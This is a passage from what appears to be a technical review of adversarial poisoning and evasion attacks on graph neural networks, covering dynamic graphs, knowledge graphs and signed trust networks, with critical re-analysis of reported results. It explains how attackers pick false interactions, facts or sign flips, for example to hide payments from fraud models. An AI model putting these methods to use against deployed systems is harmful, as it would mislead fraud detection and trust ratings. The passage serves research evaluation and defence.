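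TIDGA is hard to classify as a poisoning or an evasion attack. Budi and Amagasa write that they trained both models on clean snapshots, but also that the attack alters the training snapshots before training. Their algorithm searches for changes without retraining the model, as an evasion attack would. Unless they retrained the model on the altered graph afterwards, the 60.10% is an evasion result. *LoReTTA* adds to the confusion by listing TGA and TD-PGD as poisoning attacks.

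Attacks on single targets also look stronger than attacks on a whole graph. Sharma and colleagues made a separate altered graph for each target link and computed one AUC over all the targets. An attacker trying to mislead a deployed model about all 200 links would have to make all the changes in the same graph, where they could interfere with one another and add up to far more than the limit. The attack by Fan and colleagues uses one altered sequence for all links, so its 12% fall on Haggle may be a greater achievement than some of TD-PGD's larger numbers.

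TIDGA's budget may have the same problem. The experiment on Reddit covered only 1,000 links because of the computation involved, which suggests that TIDGA also attacked links one by one. If so, the budget of 50 changes applied to each link separately.

*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Discrete Time Dynamic Graphs* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also studies attacks on models of snapshot sequences, along with a defense. A shared benchmark would help with all of these comparisons. Radoslaw comes closest to one, but its node count varies between 151 and 167 because researchers selected nodes differently.

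### Do changes carry over to later snapshots?

*LoReTTA* argues that changes to a snapshot sequence affect only the snapshot in which they occur and "lack temporal propagation". Whether this is true depends on the model and on whether the attack happens before or after training.

After training, EvolveGCN-O's weights don't depend on the graphs, so only the most recent snapshot can influence the prediction of the next one. This could explain why EvolveGCN-O was so easy to attack, since it has no older, unaltered data to dilute a change. It could also explain why the online attack on UCI lost so little effectiveness, since the attacker can see almost everything it needs when that snapshot arrives.

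In models that carry node states forward or read the whole history, changing one snapshot can affect predictions for later ones. DDNE, for example, joins its representations of all the input snapshots before predicting, so each snapshot can directly affect the output. In one Radoslaw example, the exhaustive version of TGA mostly changed earlier snapshots and the greedy version mostly changed recent ones, yet both lowered the target link's probability by similar amounts. One link is weak evidence, but the result suggests that the effects of a change aren't limited to the snapshot where it is made.

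Better evidence comes from an experiment that Fan and colleagues ran for another purpose. They attacked the six, eight or ten most recent snapshots of a ten-snapshot history, with the same limit for each snapshot. The model's F1 score fell further as the attack included older snapshots. If changes to the older snapshots had no effect beyond those snapshots, extending the attack to them should have made no difference. The comparison is imperfect because the choice of popular and neglected nodes also depended on which snapshots the attack left alone.

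TIDGA's position weight rests on the idea that early changes have more time to spread, but its results don't fit this explanation. After training, early changes can spread in GC-LSTM but not in EvolveGCN-O, yet the weighting helped only with EvolveGCN-O. Budi and Amagasa say that early changes build up through EvolveGCN-O's chain of weights, and they support this with an equation in which the weights depend on node representations. That equation resembles EvolveGCN-H, but they tested EvolveGCN-O, and their own description of the experiment says that its weights don't depend on node representations.

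If they did retrain the models on altered data, early changes could matter for EvolveGCN-O after all, because every training snapshot helps determine the learned parameters. The effect would then come from training rather than the chain of weights. *LoReTTA*'s claim would be wrong in that case too, both for EvolveGCN-O and for any other model trained on the whole sequence.

The placement of the changes can't settle the matter either, because it shows where the search put its edits, not how much each one contributed. The paper also doesn't say which of the two models the placements on Radoslaw and Reddit come from. The late placement on Reddit is consistent both with early changes whose effect fades and with early changes whose effect never spreads to later snapshots. To separate these possibilities, researchers could keep a trained model fixed, alter one snapshot at a time by the same amount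 and measure how much the final prediction changes. For EvolveGCN-O, the effect should be exactly zero for every snapshot except the last one in the input. For GC-LSTM, the effect should be smaller for older snapshots, and an attacker could use the rate of decline to estimate when a change is too early to be useful.

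## Experiments on streams of timestamped interactions

In an event stream, the attacker adds or deletes single interactions instead of editing whole snapshots. T-SPEAR (2024), LoReTTA (2025) and the High Impact Attack (2025) do this before the victim trains its model. MemFreezing (2025) targets the node memories of a model already in use.

The three poisoning attacks are easier to compare than the attacks on snapshots, because all three were tested on the same four models: TGN, JODIE, TGAT and DySAT. None of these models is newer than 2020. All three papers measure link prediction by MRR, given here as a percentage. The tests of T-SPEAR and the High Impact Attack use 100 random false links per true one, so guessing would score about 5%.

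### How T-SPEAR picks false interactions

T-SPEAR, the first dedicated poisoning attack on event streams, adds interactions that a model would score as unlikely. The attacker doesn't know the victim model's design or parameters, so Lee and colleagues train a TGN as a surrogate to score, from 0 to 1, how likely any two nodes are to interact at a given time. The victim later trains on the false interactions as if they were real, so it learns to predict interactions between nodes that rarely interact, and its node memories store misleading information.

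The attack works through the stream in batches of 600 real interactions. With a 30% budget, each batch receives 180 false ones, in three steps:

1. Draw 180 times from the distribution of real interaction times.
2. Score every possible pair among the nodes that were active in the previous batch.
3. Choose 180 low-scoring pairs and assign the times to them at random.

Lee and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs nodes so that the total score is as low as possible and no two pairs share a node. Taking the 180 lowest scores tends to reuse the same few nodes, which is conspicuous and leaves most of the graph undamaged. Suppose the surrogate gives these scores to two users and two pages.

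| | Page 1 | Page 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| User 2 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The two lowest scores both belong to user 1. The algorithm matches user 1 with page 2 and user 2 with page 1, for a total of 0.09, compared with 0.22 for the other matching. If one round yields too few pairs, the attack runs more rounds without the pairs already chosen, then takes the lowest-scoring pairs from all rounds.

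Because the times are random, T-SPEAR doesn't look for moments when a false interaction would do the most harm.

### What T-SPEAR achieved

The table gives TGN's MRR after T-SPEAR and after the same number of random insertions. MOOC records students' visits to parts of online courses.

| Dataset | No attack | Random, 10% | T-SPEAR, 10% | Random, 30% | T-SPEAR, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 |
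| MOOC | 61.8 | 58.7 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 48.2 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 44.5 | 43.6 | 42.5 | 41.6 |

Across the four models and four datasets (the fourth is Bitcoin-OTC), T-SPEAR with a 30% budget lowered MRR by 18.9% on average. Random insertions lowered it by 14.7%, so most of the damage came from the amount of false data. A rule that links nodes with low PageRank, a measure of a node's importance based on its links, lowered it by 16.4%. On Bitcoin-OTC, that rule lowered MRR more than T-SPEAR did for JODIE and TGAT, although Lee and colleagues write that T-SPEAR consistently outperformed the alternatives.

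They also found T-SPEAR particularly effective against TGN and JODIE, and attribute this to the memory that both models keep. Their results only partly support this. On MOOC, TGN's MRR fell by 22%, about the same as for TGAT and DySAT, which have no such memory. JODIE's fell by 39%, but random insertions alone lowered it by 36%. T-SPEAR's lead over random insertions on MOOC was largest against TGN, but the surrogate was also a TGN, which could explain that lead equally well. The attack still worked when the surrogate's representations were between half and four times as long as the victim's.

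A bigger problem is that Lee and colleagues added false interactions to the validation and test data as well as the training data. They scored only predictions for real links, but TGN's memories contained false interactions when it made those predictions. The results therefore combine the effects of poisoning and evasion.

### *LoReTTA*: delete first, then replace

*LoReTTA*, from November 2025, alters only the training data and needs no surrogate. It deletes the interactions it ranks as most important and replaces each with a false one. The paper tests 16 ways of choosing which interactions to delete. Some rank single interactions with a static measure, such as how many edges the two nodes have accumulated so far. Most of the others delete interactions at moments when the importance of nodes changes sharply.

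The attack measures importance over time with temporal PageRank, which is based on the time-respecting paths that lead to a node. Paths have less weight if they are longer or go through busy nodes. Each other interaction a node has between the path's arrival and departure multiplies the path's weight by a number $\beta$ below 1. If $\beta = 0.5$ and B makes three other payments between receiving A's money and paying C, the path from A to C has an eighth of the weight it would have without those payments.

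The attack computes these scores for all nodes at each time and compares each list with the previous one. Cosine distance, one of the better measures for this comparison, measures shifts in relative importance, so doubling every score gives a distance of zero. For three nodes, a change in scores from (4, 3, 0) to (3, 4, 0) gives a distance of 0.04, and a change from (4, 3, 0) to (0, 3, 4) gives 0.64.

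The false interactions follow the rules on timestamps, recent activity and degrees described earlier. The attack is faster than T-SPEAR because it has no surrogate to train. It took 370 seconds on Wikipedia, compared with 4,299, and 434 seconds on UCI, compared with 996.

*LoReTTA* also reports a rerun of T-SPEAR on training data alone. The table gives TGN's MRR under attacks with 30% budgets. The simple deletion rule in the table removes links between nodes with few connections.

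| Dataset | No attack | Random insertion | T-SPEAR, rerun | Plain deletion | *LoReTTA*, degree | *LoReTTA*, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 50.5 | 66.2 | 54.1 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 29.7 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 20.1 | 23.3 |
| Enron | 27.9 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 47.6 | 12.3 | 20.3 |

In this rerun, T-SPEAR had no advantage over random insertion. Averaged over the 14 combinations of model and dataset, T-SPEAR lowered MRR by 24% and random insertion by 25%. Its earlier lead may have come from the false interactions in the test period, which distort the memories the model is using at that moment.

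### What the 29.47% measures

The abstract of *LoReTTA* reports an average fall of 29.47% across four datasets and four models. By dataset, the falls are 15.6% on Enron, 28.8% on UCI, 31.5% on Wikipedia and 42.0% on MOOC. These four numbers average 29.47%, and all match results for TGN, so the average doesn't seem to include the other three models.

The figures are also in different units, with Enron, MOOC and UCI in percentage points and Wikipedia as a relative fall. On Enron, TGN's MRR fell from 27.9 to 12.3, which is 15.6 points, or 56% in relative terms. Averaging the relative falls in the paper's appendix over all 14 combinations gives 37% to 49%, depending on the ranking rule, so the headline figure understates the measured damage.

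The larger figures are also open to doubt. For ten of the combinations, the unattacked scores are identical to those of Lee and colleagues, including the standard deviations, so the researchers probably reused them. If their own runs used different settings, some of the apparent damage would come from the settings rather than the attack.

Two results suggest this. Lee and colleagues measured an MRR of 55.4 for TGN on MOOC after random insertions throughout the data, but in the later paper TGN scored only 31.9 after random insertions in the training data alone. This difference has another possible explanation, because a model trained on false data and tested on clean data might do worse than one trained and tested on false data. The Enron result is harder to explain. Deleting 30% of the training emails raised TGN's score from 27.9 to between 41 and 54, depending on the deletion rule.

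Comparing attacks within the paper is safer. On MOOC, TGN scored 20.1 under the degree version of *LoReTTA* and 31.9 under random insertion. Some of that difference comes from *LoReTTA* making twice as many changes.

### Where simpler attacks did as well

Deletion alone often did more damage on the Wikipedia dataset than deletion followed by replacement. Three of the four deletion rules beat every version of the attack in the main comparison against TGN, and all four did against DySAT.

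*LoReTTA* attributes this to Wikipedia users' tendency to stay within one subject, so deleting their edits removes useful information. The false edits then connect unrelated subjects, which may help the model generalize and so undo part of the harm.

The paper's results for random deletion with and without replacement can be used to test this explanation. DySAT's MRR was 41.6 after deletion alone and 48.1 when the attack also added false edits, as the explanation predicts. But JODIE's MRR was 40.1 after deletion alone and 24.2 with the false edits. Against TGAT, every attack that only inserted edits, including the random one, did more damage than any version of *LoReTTA*. Whether false edits help the attacker on Wikipedia therefore depends on the model.

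Ranking interactions to choose which ones to replace also helps the attack more on some datasets than on others. On UCI, replacing randomly chosen messages lowered TGN's MRR to 17.4, and the ranked versions in the main comparison lowered it to between 15.4 and 17.5. On Enron, replacing random emails had almost no effect, while replacing those between well-connected people cut the score by more than half. Rankings based on time were not always better than static ones. For TGN, cosine distance worked best on Wikipedia and UCI, but static measures worked best on MOOC and Enron.

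### When more data made the attack weaker

*LoReTTA* also tested attackers who know only part of the training data. With the static PageRank rule on Wikipedia, an attacker who knew 20% of the data lowered TGN's MRR to 61.2, while one who knew 80% lowered it only to 67.4. The degree rule showed the same pattern, the cosine version's results changed little, and there was no clear trend on UCI.

The researchers suggest that better-informed attackers delete more links at well-connected nodes, where many links are redundant. But an attacker can always ignore some of its data, so the result reveals a weakness in the ranking rules, not an advantage of knowing less. According to the appendix, the interactions deleted with less data are always a subset of those deleted with more, so the better-informed attacker did less harm despite deleting more.

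On UCI, the pattern doesn't hold when attackers know all the data. TGN's MRR was 32 to 36 when attackers knew between 20% and 80% of the data, but 15 to 18 in the main experiments, where they knew all of it. Either the last fifth of the data helps attackers a great deal, or the two experiments differed in some other way.

### The High Impact Attack

*Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, from September 2025, combines deletion with a surrogate. Its attacker sees the training data but not the victim's design, parameters or predictions. The High Impact Attack ranks each node $v$ by

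$$\text{Impact}(v) = 0.5\,\Delta d_v + 0.3\,C_B(v) + 0.2\,d_v^{\text{intra}}$$

The first term is how fast the node is gaining edges. The second is its betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through it. The third counts the node's edges within its own community, a group of densely connected nodes.

In a network of 9,000 nodes, betweenness as the paper defines it can reach tens of millions and make the other two terms negligible. The weights make sense only if the researchers rescaled the terms first, but they don't describe doing this.

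The attack allocates 60% of its budget to fast-growing nodes and 40% to nodes that connect communities. A surrogate TGN then scores how likely each interaction is. The attack deletes real interactions from the most likely 15% and adds false ones from the least likely 10%. At most 15% of the interactions qualify for deletion, so if the attack uses its full 30% budget, at least half the changes must be additions.

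At that budget, the attack lowered MRR by an average of 35.55% across five datasets and four models. TGN's MRR on Wikipedia fell from 80.5 to 46.3, although it still ranked the true page among the top ten candidates 70% of the time. The researchers also tested weaker versions of the attack on Wikipedia.

| Version | TGN's MRR |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 46.3 |
| Only fast-growing nodes | 46.8 |
| Only nodes that connect communities | 47.9 |
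| No community detection | 50.1 |
| Deletions only | 50.9 |
| Additions only | 52.5 |
| Random choice of nodes | 55.9 |

The choice of nodes and the mix of deletions and additions clearly matter. How the budget is divided between two types of node may not matter, because changing the division made less difference than the full attack's standard deviation of 2.1. The choice of nodes was less useful on some other datasets. On LastFM, data from a music service, selecting nodes by degree left an MRR of 16.2, lower than the 18.6 left by the full attack. On Reddit, TGN scored 51.3 after random changes and 49.5 after the full attack.

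*Strategic High-Impact Assaults* reports that T-SPEAR reduces performance by 23.70% on average, but its comparison of T-SPEAR with the High Impact Attack is unreliable. Its T-SPEAR scores for TGN on Wikipedia and MOOC are identical to those of Lee and colleagues, who poisoned all the data, while the High Impact Attack changed only the training data. When *LoReTTA* reran T-SPEAR on the training data alone, TGN scored 32.1 on MOOC, lower than the 38.0 it scored under the High Impact Attack.

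The Reddit results also likely contain an error. JODIE's unattacked score and its scores under five attacks are the same as those Lee and colleagues reported for MOOC, and their study didn't include Reddit. The comparison between versions of the attack doesn't depend on these numbers.

### Freezing a model's memory

MemFreezing attacks a model after training by making its node memories uninformative. To check that this would do harm, Dai and colleagues first forced all memories in TGN and JODIE to stay at zero, and accuracy on the Wikipedia data dropped considerably. A real attacker can't hold memories fixed like this, so the attack relies on groups of neighboring nodes to keep each other's memories stable.

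Suppose an update keeps 80% of a node's old value and takes 20% from its partner. If a node frozen at 1 interacts with a normal node at 0, the frozen node's value falls to 0.8. If it then interacts with another node frozen at 1, its value rises to 0.84. Interactions with frozen neighbors thus partly reverse the weakening of the attack by normal interactions.

The attack chooses a third of its victims as roots and adds two neighbors of each. For a root $u$ with neighbors $k$, it designs fake messages that minimize

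$$L_u = \sum_k \Big[\mathrm{MSE}(s_k^*,\, s_k^+) + \mathrm{MSE}(s_u^+,\, s_k^+)\Big]$$

MSE is the mean squared error, $s^+$ is a memory after the update, and $s_k^*$ is the stable state that $k$'s memory settles into when its neighbors have similar memories. The first term moves each neighbor toward its stable state, and the second makes the root match its neighbors. One set of memories can satisfy both terms because different nodes were found to have similar stable states. The attack also simulates future neighbors, so the frozen state spreads to nodes that appear later.

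In a presentation of the work, Dai and colleagues show that the victims' memories normally change drastically over time but stay nearly constant under the attack. This is evidence for the proposed mechanism that the fall in accuracy alone would not provide.

*Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) traces a prediction back through the model's memory to the past events that shaped it, which earlier explanation methods did not do. This is meant to make predictions easier to trust, but it could also make the memory easier to target, because an attacker could use a list of influential events to choose which ones to delete or imitate.

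### Who could carry out these attacks?

The four attacks assume very different attackers.

| Attack | Data the attacker sees | Knowledge of the model | Changes | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPEAR | All of it, including the test period | None | Adds interactions | Before training, and in the test period |
| *LoReTTA* | Training data | None | Deletes and adds interactions | Before training |
| High Impact Attack | Training data | None | Deletes and adds interactions | Before training |
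| MemFreezing | Everything up to the attack | Parameters and node memories | Adds accounts and interactions | After training |

MemFreezing requires the most knowledge of the model but the least control over the data. A fraudster can open accounts and send payments, but would need a leak or a publicly available model to learn the parameters. Dai and colleagues suggest that attackers could get them through insiders or model extraction (reconstructing a model from its outputs). They also ran black-box tests.

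*LoReTTA* and the High Impact Attack need no knowledge of the model, but the attacker must be able to delete records. With a 30% budget on the Wikipedia training data, *LoReTTA* deletes about 33,000 edits and adds as many false ones. These results are useful as a worst case for a compromised data store, but they reveal little about the threat from an outsider who can only add interactions.

The best evidence about that outsider comes from T-SPEAR with a 10% budget. It lowered TGN's MRR by 12% on Wikipedia, 11% on MOOC and 1% on UCI, where the drop was smaller than the standard deviation. Random insertions lowered it by 9% on Wikipedia and 5% on MOOC, and had no effect on UCI. Choosing the false interactions carefully therefore added between two and six percentage points to the loss, and even this attacker could insert false interactions in the test period.

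Smaller attacks may do more harm per change. On Wikipedia, raising the budget of false edits from 0 to 10% lowered TGN's MRR by 9.5 points, from 10 to 20% by another 7.3, and from 20 to 30% by another 3.7. *LoReTTA* and the High Impact Attack also show damage leveling off as the budget grows. But none of the three poisoning papers lists a score for a budget below 10%. If the damage were proportional, a 1% budget of about 1,600 edits would lower TGN's MRR on Wikipedia by roughly one point. With a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs would be too few to detect this drop reliably.

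Average MRR is also the wrong measure for many attackers. A fraudster wants the model to be wrong about a few particular accounts and doesn't care how well it predicts everyone else's payments. On snapshots, TGA can hide a chosen link with ten or fewer changes. The three poisoning attacks on event streams are designed only to lower the average, so their results don't show how few false payments would hide a real one.

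## Experiments that change relation types, signs and weights

The attacks on event streams add and delete interactions, but none changes the amount of a payment that stays in the record. Most attacks on graphs with edge attributes likewise only add or delete whole edges, along with their types, signs or weights. Far fewer keep the edge and change its attribute, for example from trust to distrust.

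A defender who compares two lists of edges will find an added payment but not an altered amount. But an altered amount has no effect on a model that ignores edge attributes.

### Moving an entity in a knowledge graph

Each fact in a knowledge graph has a subject, a relation type and an object, as in (Paris, capital of, France). An embedding model represents every entity and relation type as a vector and learns to give true facts high scores, so it can fill in missing ones. TransE, an early model, learns vectors such that, for a true fact, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector roughly equals the object's vector.

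Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, made chosen facts look implausible by adding or deleting other facts before training. They tried to change the model's representations of entities because those of relation types are much harder to change. Freebase, a large knowledge graph, had over 30 million entities but only 1,345 relation types, so a few false facts hardly affect what a model learns about any one type.

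The attack first calculates the shift $\epsilon$ in an entity's vector $h$ that would lower the target fact's score fastest. It then rates each fact it could delete:

$$\eta^- = f(h, r_i, t_i) - \lambda f(h + \epsilon, r_i, t_i)$$

Here $f$ is the plausibility score, $r_i$ and $t_i$ are the fact's relation and object, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The best facts to delete are plausible at the entity's current position and implausible at the position the attacker wants. For additions, the two terms swap signs.

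Suppose all vectors are single numbers, $\lambda = 1$, and $f$ is minus the distance between $h + r$ and $t$. The entity $h$ is at 0 and the attacker wants to move it to −1. A fact with $r = 2$ and $t = 2$ fits exactly when the entity is at 0 and is off by 1 when it is at −1, so deleting the fact has a benefit of 1. Deleting a fact with $r = 1$ and $t = 0$ has a benefit of −1, because that fact already pulls the entity toward −1. The attacker would delete the first fact and add more like the second.

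The tests used 100 target facts from each of two datasets, FB15k (part of Freebase) and WN18 (part of WordNet, a database of word meanings). For each target, the attacker could delete four facts or add eight on FB15k, and delete one or add six on WN18. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model ranked the correct entity among its top ten.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | Random deletion | Chosen deletion | Random addition | Chosen addition |
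|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | TransE | 49 | 54 | 37 | 46 | 42 |
| FB15k | TransR | 52 | 49 | 41 | 42 | 41 |
| FB15k | RESCAL | 42 | 38 | 30 | 40 | 39 |
| WN18 | TransE | 70 | 71 | 26 | 68 | 53 |
| WN18 | TransR | 73 | 68 | 24 | 71 | 51 |
| WN18 | RESCAL | 72 | 67 | 5 | 69 | 57 |

Deleting one well-chosen fact per target on WN18 did more damage than adding six. On FB15k, chosen additions were only one to four points more harmful than random ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to WN18 having fewer facts per entity.

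They also describe these budgets as low enough to go unnoticed, which is doubtful for the additions. WN18 has 141,442 training facts about 40,943 entities, so the average entity appears in about seven facts. Adding six false ones would nearly double that number.

An indirect version of the attack changes only facts about the target's neighbors. Even with much larger budgets, up to 60 additions per target on FB15k, it lowered the top-ten rate by only two to nine points. The rate fell in all 12 comparisons, so the effect is probably real, but random changes in the direct tests moved the rate by −10 to +5 points.

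### Estimating the effect of one false fact

*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduced CRIAGE, a method that estimates a false fact's effect without retraining the model for every candidate. CRIAGE considers only facts with the same object as the target.

One of the models they attacked, DistMult, scores a fact as $z \cdot e_o$. The vector $z$ is the entry-by-entry product of the subject's and relation's vectors, and $e_o$ is the object's vector. A false fact with its own vector $z'$ shifts the object by about

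$$\Delta e_o = (1-\varphi)\big(H_o + \varphi(1-\varphi)\, z' z'^{\top}\big)^{-1} z'$$

and the target's score by $z \cdot \Delta e_o$. Here $\varphi$ is the probability that the model gave the false fact before the attack. The matrix $H_o$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss, which measure how firmly the existing facts hold the object in place.

For example, take $e_o = (0, 1)$ and $z = (1.5, 1)$, so the target's score is 1. Let $H_o$ be four times the identity matrix and the false fact's vector be $(-2, 0)$, which gives $\varphi = 0.5$. Adding the false fact moves the object's embedding to $(-0.2, 1)$ and lowers the target's score to 0.7. If the existing facts constrained the embedding more strongly, with $H_o$ at 40 times the identity, the score would drop only to about 0.96. This fits the finding that entities with many facts are harder to attack.

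On two small knowledge graphs, the estimate ranked candidate facts almost the same way as retraining did, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. Larger graphs also have too many candidates for the attacker to score. YAGO3-10, with 123,170 entities and 37 relation types, has about 4.5 million possible false facts per target. CRIAGE therefore searches for the best vector $z'$ by gradient steps and uses a separate network to convert it into a subject and a relation.

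The next table gives the percentage of test facts for which the model ranked the right answer first. The strongest version of CRIAGE chooses between lowering the target's score and raising its closest rival's score.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | Random false fact | Strongest CRIAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | DistMult | 93.1 | 91.1 | 77.9 |
| WN18 | ConvE | 93.3 | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| YAGO3-10 | DistMult | 37.0 | 34.9 | 26.9 |
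| YAGO3-10 | ConvE | 41.2 | 38.4 | 31.9 |

The paper's introduction gives larger falls, of up to 27.3% on WN18 and 50.7% on YAGO3-10. These come from 100 facts per dataset that the model had ranked correctly by the narrowest margins, where even a random false fact lowered DistMult's score by about 10 to 12 points. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also call the YAGO3-10 models more robust. Those models did lose fewer percentage points than the WN18 models, but DistMult lost a larger share of its correct answers on YAGO3-10 (27%) than on WN18 (16%).

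Many of CRIAGE's false facts are attempts to change the object's apparent type, for example by giving a person a relation that normally belongs to a place. A check of relation types could reject such facts. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) builds such a check into its attack, which adds a relation between two entities only if the graph already has that relation between entities of the same categories as these two. In a graph of cyberthreats, "launched by" can link an attack to a piece of malware.

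Attackers can also add false facts that exploit patterns a model has learned. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, raised the scores of decoy facts to outrank the target. To hide the fact that A is married to B, an attacker could add "C is married to A". A model that has learned that marriage is symmetric would then score C higher as A's spouse. Of the three patterns they tried (symmetry, inversion and composition), only attacks based on symmetry worked across all four models and both datasets.

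None of these attacks changes the relation type of an existing fact. An attacker allowed to both delete and add facts could do this in two steps, but the searches treat each step as a separate edit and don't look for good relabelings.

### Facts with dates

A temporal knowledge graph also gives each fact a time, as in (company X, acquires, company Y, March 2025). Attacks designed for such graphs seem to be rare, if any exist, although researchers are still developing models for them. *Bridging Graph Structure and Knowledge-Guided Editing for Interpretable Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) presents a model that predicts future events by combining a temporal GNN with a large language model. The GNN finds chains of facts that fit together in structure and time, and a later stage uses outside knowledge to correct inconsistencies.

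Here an attacker could change only a fact's date. Changing the acquisition date to 2027 might break a genuine chain or complete a false one. The later stage might catch the wrong date using outside knowledge, but that knowledge is likely to be most limited for recent and obscure events.

### Graphs with several kinds of nodes and edges

Researchers study similar questions on heterogeneous graphs with different models, usually for node classification. A graph is heterogeneous if it has more than one type of node or edge, as in a network of accounts linked by both payments and refunds.

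*HGAttack* (2024) explains that attacks such as FGA do poorly here because they choose edges by gradient alone and ignore the different meanings of the relations. *HGAttack* is an evasion attack on chosen nodes, and it too changes only which edges exist.

*Top K Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Attacks on Heterogeneous Graph Node Classification* (2024) uses trial and error to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. *HeTa* (2025) proposes a general attack model that works relation by relation and is intended to carry over to new graphs. In *Blackknife* (2026), the attacker can't query the victim model and rewires edges within each relation.

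Attacks in this literature rarely relabel edges, and *Blackknife*'s definitions suggest why. *Blackknife* identifies a relation type by the types of the two nodes it joins, such as author to paper. If the endpoints fix the type, an attacker can't relabel an edge without also changing its endpoints. The endpoints don't fix the type in knowledge graphs and payment networks, where two people can be colleagues or spouses, and a transfer between two accounts can be a payment or a refund.

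### Turning trust into distrust

Signed networks offer the clearest evidence on attribute changes. The usual task is to predict missing signs, positive for trust and negative for distrust.

Many models for this task draw on balance theory, from social psychology. A triangle is balanced if it has an even number of negative edges. Three people who all trust one another form a balanced triangle, and so do two friends who share an enemy. If A trusts both B and C but they distrust each other, the triangle is unbalanced. The balance degree is the share of triangles that are balanced:

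$$D_3 = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(A^3) + \mathrm{Tr}(|A|^3)}{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(|A|^3)}$$

$A$ is the matrix of edge signs, $|A|$ is the same matrix without the minus signs, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal. $\mathrm{Tr}(|A|^3)$ counts every triangle, while $\mathrm{Tr}(A^3)$ adds the balanced ones and subtracts the unbalanced ones.

Flipping an edge's sign switches every triangle that contains it between balanced and unbalanced. Suppose A, B, C and D all trust one another, which gives four balanced triangles. Flipping A–B unbalances two of them. Flipping C–D as well unbalances the other two, so the balance degree drops to zero after flipping two of the six edges. If the second flip is A–C instead, triangle ABC becomes balanced again and ACD becomes unbalanced, so the balance degree stays at one half. Flipping two edges chosen at random would reach zero one time in five.

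Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Attacks against Signed Graph Analysis via Balance Poisoning*, turned this into an attack called balance-attack. The attacker sees the training graph but not the model, and repeatedly uses the gradient of $D_3$ to choose the sign flip that most damages balance. The real networks tested had balance degrees of about 0.85 to 0.9 before the attack. Flipping 5% of signs this way lowered them to between 0.35 and 0.55, while flipping 20% at random left them at around 0.65.

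*Towards Secrecy-Aware Attacks Against Trust Prediction in Signed Social Networks* (Zhu, Michalak and colleagues, 2022) introduces FlipAttack, a rival method that also flips signs. The researchers designed it against two models that aren't GNNs, with full knowledge of both. One is a logistic regression on nine counts, such as the number of people two users both trust. The basic attack disturbed balance so much that the researchers' own detectors could spot it, so they added penalties that help it evade detection while weakening it only slightly.

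In *Adversarial Robustness of Link Sign Prediction in Signed Graphs*, Zhou, Ai and colleagues (2024) tested both attacks on nine existing models. The table gives the AUC of four of these models on Bitcoin-Alpha, a network of trust ratings between Bitcoin traders.

| Model | No attack | Balance-attack, 5% | Balance-attack, 20% | FlipAttack, 5% | FlipAttack, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGCN | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
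| SDGNN | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| RSGNN | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| UGCL | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

At 20%, FlipAttack did more damage in 17 of the 18 pairings of the nine models with the two Bitcoin networks, so lowering balance as far as possible is not the most harmful way to flip signs.

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers used balance-attack to flip 10% of the signs on Bitcoin-Alpha, then adjusted signs to restore balance. Balance rose from 0.20 to 0.99, but SGCN's AUC rose only from 0.692 to 0.696. Many patterns of signs are balanced, and the repaired graph matched even fewer of the original signs than the attacked graph did. This also suggests that the false signs themselves cause the harm, and that balance is mainly useful for choosing which signs to flip.

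The attack looks less effective when compared with random flips. The 2023 tests used RSGNN, a model built to withstand random noise. With 5% of signs flipped, its accuracy on Bitcoin-Alpha fell from 88% to 83% under random flips and to 76% under balance-attack. With 20% flipped, it fell to 68% and 63%, so random flips alone caused most of the drop seen under the attack. On Slashdot, a network of friends and foes on a technology news site, the two did almost equal harm at 5%. Accuracy is also a poor measure here. About 94% of Bitcoin-Alpha's ratings are positive, so a model that always predicted trust would be more accurate than RSGNN was even before the attack.

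That imbalance makes large attacks easy to spot. Only 1,536 of the 24,186 ratings are negative, and flipping 20% means changing 4,837. Even an attacker who turned every negative rating positive would have to turn about 3,300 positive ones negative, which would more than double the number of negative ratings. The 5% attacks are more worrying because they need not change that number.

A trader, however, can change only their own ratings. Bu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of indirect attacks against trust prediction via preferential path*, considered attackers who add new ratings, arguing that removing existing ones is hard. One of the systems they attacked, FGA (the fairness and goodness algorithm, unrelated to the gradient attack), gives each user two scores. Goodness is the average rating a user receives, weighted by the fairness of the raters. Fairness depends on how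 closely a user's own ratings match the goodness of the people they rate.

This lets an attacker harm someone without rating them. Suppose U gives the top rating, +1, to both T and V, who have no other ratings, and all fairness scores start at 1. Three attackers rate V at −1, and V's goodness drops to −0.5. Because U rated V highly, U's fairness drops to 0.625, which lowers T's goodness from 1 to 0.625 in the next round, even though the attackers rated only V. Earlier work had found indirect attacks on this system ineffective, but Bu and colleagues argue that they can succeed if the attacker chooses the right paths. These attacks create new edges with chosen values, so they are not strictly attribute changes.

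### Changing the weights of existing edges

In *IGA-LWP*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed only link weights. The model under attack predicts the missing weight of a link, such as the number of messages between two students, and the attacker alters the weights of other links to make the prediction wrong.
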